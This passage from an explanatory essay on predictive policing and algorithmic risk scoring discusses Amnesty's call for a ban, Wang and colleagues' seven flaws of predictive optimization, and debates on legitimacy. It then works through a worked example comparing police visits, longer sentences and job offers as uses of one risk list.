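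Amnesty International found in 2025 that at least 33 British police forces had used predictive tools, 32 of them to forecast places and 11 to assess people. It argued that such tools entrench racism and undermine the presumption of innocence. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amnesty called for a ban on AI risk profiling, saying the systems are discriminatory and can give misleading results that violate human rights law. A developer might claim to have fixed the discrimination and misleading results, but Amnesty could still argue for a ban based on the presumption of innocence.

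Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* advises Britain not to copy the AI Act, whose safeguards it calls "at best vague and at worst circumventable". The uncertainty over people with old arrests supports that criticism. But the ban clearly covers the shop assistant, and Britain has no equivalent rule to protect her.

### The case against a ban

Police and ministers mostly answer that rules can control the risks while keeping the benefits. Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police chief warns against law updates amid substantial tech expansion* (2026) reports that Mark Rowley, who leads London's police, wants to use much more AI to "regain the advantage" over criminals and fears new legislation could slow this down. Even the European Commission accepts that crime prediction can help forces with few officers use their time efficiently and act before a crime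 happens.

The Home Office cites results from facial recognition to support its case for regulated technology. In a pilot of about six months, fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests, and police reported that crime there fell by 10.5% from the previous year. These results do little to help in deciding about risk scores, because facial recognition looks for people police already want for some reason. The fall in crime was also not compared with crime in another area, so the cameras may not have caused all of it.

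A better argument against a broad ban concerns people already convicted of crimes. Police in England and Wales use the Active Risk Management System to help decide how closely to supervise registered sex offenders after their release. Past offences are obviously relevant to that decision. New clause 30 would have barred predictions based on past criminal behaviour, and a court reading it literally might have applied it to this system. Officers would still have had to choose whom to visit most often, with less help. The EU's narrower wording avoids this problem, but it also leaves the invented man unsure whether police may visit him over three old arrests.

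## How can one decide whether a proposed system should be built?

Except for uses the EU bans, the law mostly lets police forces, courts and city councils decide whether to build a scoring system. A council that starts by asking about bias has usually already assumed that the system will exist. It does better to ask first what officials will do to the people the system flags, and to leave until last the question of how its errors are divided between groups.

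*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists 27 questions for people deciding whether to build a system. These mostly test whether the system does what its developers promise, so a council needs to ask other questions as well.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict something about an individual's future and then make a decision about that individual. COMPAS is one such system. PredPol is not, because its forecasts concern places, and neither is software that applies eligibility rules written by welfare staff, because it learns nothing from data. Wang and colleagues don't say that everything outside the category is acceptable. That claim would be hard to defend, since Pasco County's spreadsheet would probably be outside it.

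"Against Predictive Optimization" examined how commonly machine learning is used to make decisions about people by predicting their futures. It reviewed 387 articles, reports, web pages and data science contests, including the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the New York Times, and found 47 potential applications. It then selected eight that were widespread, important in people's lives, still in use and well enough documented to study. One was COMPAS, which predicts reoffending. The others predict child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of school, loan repayment, suicide, medical need and life insurance risk. Developers commonly claimed that such systems were accurate, fair and faster than staff.

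Wang and colleagues then described seven flaws:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. One student may be likely to drop out because of failing grades and another because of a move to a different city, and tutoring helps only the first.
2. The target variable often isn't what officials care about. A medical tool called ImpactPro predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need, which underrates people who have trouble getting care.
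3. The training data rarely match the place where officials use the tool. In some jurisdictions that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so courts detain too many people.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict. In one study, machine learning with thousands of facts about each child predicted how the children would fare about as well as simple models with a few variables.
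5. Engineers can't remove differences in performance between groups, because the measures of fairness conflict when base rates differ.
6. Proper appeals use up the savings. A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often from incorrect data that they had no way to challenge, and the government resigned over it.
7. People adapt to the measure. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether "a hungry person has a right to steal", and most of them can guess the better answer.

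Wang and colleagues checked eight applications for seven flaws and found some evidence of every flaw in every application. In 34 of the 56 combinations the evidence was only partial or circumstantial, which they attribute partly to secretive companies and a lack of research. The eight applications are also not a random sample. They show that the flaws are common among prominent, high-stakes systems, but extending this finding to the whole category depends on the argument that the flaws come from steps every developer has to take.

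That argument is stronger for some flaws than for others. No developer can avoid the conflict between fairness measures, but neither can a human judge. Developers can address other flaws by replacing a complicated model with one that people can read, or by testing the decision as well as the prediction. Wang and colleagues recommend both, and note that each such change moves a system a little further from their definition.

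Campaigners, journalists and developers can all use the 27 questions, which include two to five for each flaw. More importantly, Wang and colleagues want developers and the agencies that buy from them to show that a system does no harm before anyone uses it. At present, critics usually have to show that a system is harmful. The difference matters most when evidence is missing. Chicago's police kept their list for three years after RAND's unfavourable evaluation. Under the proposed rule, they would have had to show that newer versions helped before using them.

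### Failing on its own terms, or lacking the right

Wang and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their February 2023 draft that the flaws make predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they wrote instead that the flaws cause it "to fail on its own terms". They had already made that second claim in the draft's introduction, so the change is mainly one of emphasis.

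A system fails on its own terms if it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promised, and a better system could meet that objection. Calling a system illegitimate is a different claim, that the people using it have no right to exercise that power over others. The draft connected the two by treating delivery on the promises as necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient. On this view, the public had put up with these systems because of the promises, so officials who broke them were exceeding the power they had been given.

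Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) reply in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that this whole approach is misdirected, because accuracy, fairness and efficiency describe how someone uses power, while legitimacy is about who is entitled to it. In their example, a person with an excellent investment record would manage a wasteful friend's finances better than the friend does, but still has no right to manage them. They acknowledge that Wang and colleagues never called the three promises sufficient, but worry that concentrating on these promises helps people who hold power illegitimately.

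Stone and Mittelstadt then consider what could confer the right. Consent fails because it has to be informed and voluntary, and a defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use scores. Appealing to reasons that every reasonable person could accept isn't enough either, since reasonable people disagree about how many harmless people a court may jail to stop one dangerous one. They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over the decision. This supports something like Green's requirement of public approval.

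The reply is correct that good performance doesn't give anyone the right to run a system. But the draft's questions are still worth asking for a council, because a system that doesn't work is no use even to those with the right to run it.

### One list, three uses

Suppose a city has a model that lists the 500 residents most likely to be involved in a shooting in the next 18 months, either as shooter or as victim. Of the 500, 60 will be victims, 40 will shoot someone and 400 will be neither. The model's errors are balanced across racial groups. The city is considering three uses:

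- Police visit everyone on the list once a month and watch them between visits.
- Judges add a year to the sentence of anyone on the list who is convicted of a crime.
- Outreach workers offer everyone on the list an 18-month job with counselling, which they can refuse.

| | Visits and surveillance | Longer sentence | Job offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to people on the list? | 18 visits each, plus watching | An extra year in prison | An offer |
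| Can the city justify it to those flagged wrongly? | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Does it work? | No good evidence that it does | Very unlikely | Promising but unproven |
| Can people see and contest the listing? | Only if police agree to tell them | Partly, in court | Yes, if the city tells them |
| Do those affected accept it? | Some neighbours may | Nobody asks the prisoner | Each person decides |
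| Are errors balanced? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model and its error rates are the same in all three columns, so the answers differ only because the uses do.

The decision has to start with what officials will do, because that determines how much harm a mistake does. Of the 9,000 visits police would make over 18 months, 7,200 would be to people who will never be involved in a shooting, 1,080 to future victims and 720 to future shooters. For the sentencing use, suppose courts convict 50 people on the list of various crimes, and these groups appear among them in the same proportions as on the whole list. Then 40 would never be involved in a shooting, six would be future victims and four would be future shooters. The six future victims would each spend an extra year in prison partly because somebody is likely to shoot them.

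The second question is whether the city could defend this to the 400. A man convicted of stealing a car would serve an extra year because of what similar people had done, and would gain almost no safety in return. This fails Jorgensen's condition that a burden people can't avoid must be outweighed by benefits to the same people. Monthly visits are a smaller burden, but the harassment in Pasco County also consisted largely of visits. A man who is offered a job has little to complain about, even if he would have stayed out of a shooting without it. Wang and colleagues likewise say that imposing burdens needs more justification than offering opportunities. The distinction is less clear if there are only 250 jobs, because an unemployed neighbour who isn't on the list loses a chance at one.

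The extra year may not work as a use of the forecast, which covers only 18 months. If the car thief's ordinary sentence is two years, the extra year begins six months after the forecast ends, so even a perfect forecast would give no reason to add it. The best evidence on whether police visits work is RAND's evaluation of Chicago's list, which found no detectable benefit to the people on it.

The evidence for the job offer is better, though mixed. Bhatt and colleagues couldn't show that READI Chicago, the programme of jobs and therapy, reduced serious violence overall. Because shootings are costly, they still estimate that it saved society between 4 and 18 times what it cost, but that estimate depends heavily on a fall in arrests that could be chance. The men referred by READI's outreach workers did best, and those workers often left out men they thought weren't ready. The city would therefore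 probably do better to give its 500 names to people who know the neighbourhood than to work down the list.

A job offer is also the easiest of the three uses to test. If the city has 250 places, it can draw lots among the 500 and compare the two halves, as READI did. Wang and colleagues already recommend partial lotteries for scarce resources, as a way to acknowledge that nobody can rank people precisely. A city could perhaps draw lots for police visits, but it couldn't decently do so for extra years in prison. Putting the burden of proof on the agency therefore makes the harshest use the hardest to justify, which seems right.

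How someone could contest a listing depends on what the list is used for. A convicted man has a hearing and a lawyer, and could show that one of his recorded arrests was really his brother's, provided that the city publishes how the model uses arrests. He still couldn't contest the rate among people like him. Someone under surveillance would first have to find out about it, and police who watch people discreetly don't want to tell them. With the job offer, complaints may well come from people who aren't on the list. For example, a man might know that somebody is looking for him but have no arrest record for the model to use, and a fair programme would let him apply.

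Acceptance is hardest to establish for coercive uses, because neighbours can't consent for the person visited. With the job offer, each person decides whether to accept. In READI, 55% of the men offered a place attended at least one day. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that poor people have fewer alternatives, which makes their consent less voluntary, and a man with no income may feel that he can't turn down a wage. But refusing leaves him no worse off, as long as the police never find out who refused. People can't freely refuse an offer that comes with a threat of harsher charges, as Chicago's did.

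The last test is whether the errors are balanced between groups, because correcting an imbalance does people good only if the system's use is worthwhile. Suppose the model missed Hispanic victims twice as often as black victims. In the job programme this would be a serious injustice, because Hispanic men in danger would get fewer offers, and correcting it would help them. In the sentencing scheme, correcting it would add years to more Hispanic prisoners' sentences. Bias can still be a reason to stop a programme that has passed every earlier test.

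### Where people would still disagree

Some would defend a much milder police use, such as a single polite visit to each of the 500 people to tell them they may be in danger. If this prevented five shootings, that would be 100 visits for each shooting prevented, and many people would accept a visit themselves on those terms. Others would say that the city should not send police to people who have done nothing to invite it, or would doubt that the police would stop at one visit. A trial could settle whether the visits prevent shootings, but not the other two disagreements.

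The job offer is also open to dispute, since giving jobs to men with long arrest records may seem unfair to unemployed neighbours who stayed out of trouble. It might also give people a reason to want a high score. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to give kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life from them. One reason it was not adopted was that patients whose kidneys failed young would have had a better chance of a transplant, which weakened the incentive to look after their kidneys. Few people would get themselves arrested for a place in a job programme, but a city would be wise to check whether any do.

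A deeper objection is that the city may not need a list. The 11 victimisations per 100 men in READI's control group were 52 times the rate for the average Chicagoan, but only 2.7 times the rate for men of similar age in the same five neighbourhoods. So a programme open to any man of that age living there would reach men victimised at a rate of about four per 100. It would need nearly three times as many places to reach the same number of future victims, but nobody would have to keep a list that the police might later ask for. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model of aid by Shirali and colleagues, in which choosing individuals works better than choosing whole areas or groups only if inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high. Neither condition clearly holds for gun violence in Chicago. Narayanan suggests that agencies compare the cost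 of a better model with the cost of helping more people. A city with a small budget and a high price per place might still reasonably prefer the list.

The order of the questions is also debatable. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) begins with whether officials can turn the decision into a prediction problem at all, using a measure that represents what they care about. Wang and colleagues leave out objections to the criminal justice system as a whole, because the official buying the software can dismiss them as someone else's responsibility. Starting with whether the system works may be the best way to persuade that official, but the question about use still has to come first, because nobody can say whether a list works without knowing what it is for.

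### Release, fraud and police misconduct

Prediction is hardest to oppose when it seems to help the people its critics care about. For example, a court could release everyone with a risk score below 10% and let judges decide all other cases as before. The people flagged by the score would benefit. If the score is wrong, a released person may hurt someone, though judges without scores make that mistake too. The case for such a rule is strong if the gains that Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found in their simulation of New York bail decisions carry over to real courts. They stress that the value of a prediction depends on how it is connected to the decision.

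In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in criminal justice, medicine, education and regulation. They found each one to be a "free lunch", meaning roughly that it benefits people at no net cost to the government. They still ask for much more development and careful evaluation, and don't conclude that governments should introduce these systems everywhere. Wang and colleagues want something similar, though the two groups clearly expect different results from the tests. A court testing the release rule should watch the people who score above 10%, because judges may start to treat a missing low score as a warning and jail more of them than before.

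The case for predicting fraud depends on whether the people flagged can absorb a mistake and get it corrected. Jorgensen thinks predictions about white-collar crime may meet her conditions. A company wrongly selected for a tax audit pays its accountants for a few extra days and can contest the result. But the Dutch parents were also subject to a fraud algorithm, and some ended up with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros.

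A police department could also score its own officers for the risk of unlawful force. The case for scoring is good if a high score leads a supervisor to review more of an officer's body-camera footage. Officers accept supervision when they take the job, they have powers over other people that residents don't have, and a wrongly flagged officer loses little. The department would need to choose the target variable carefully, because complaints probably depend partly on where and when an officer works. But if it sacked officers for a high score alone, it would be punishing them for what similar officers had done. An objection to treating defendants that way would apply to officers too.
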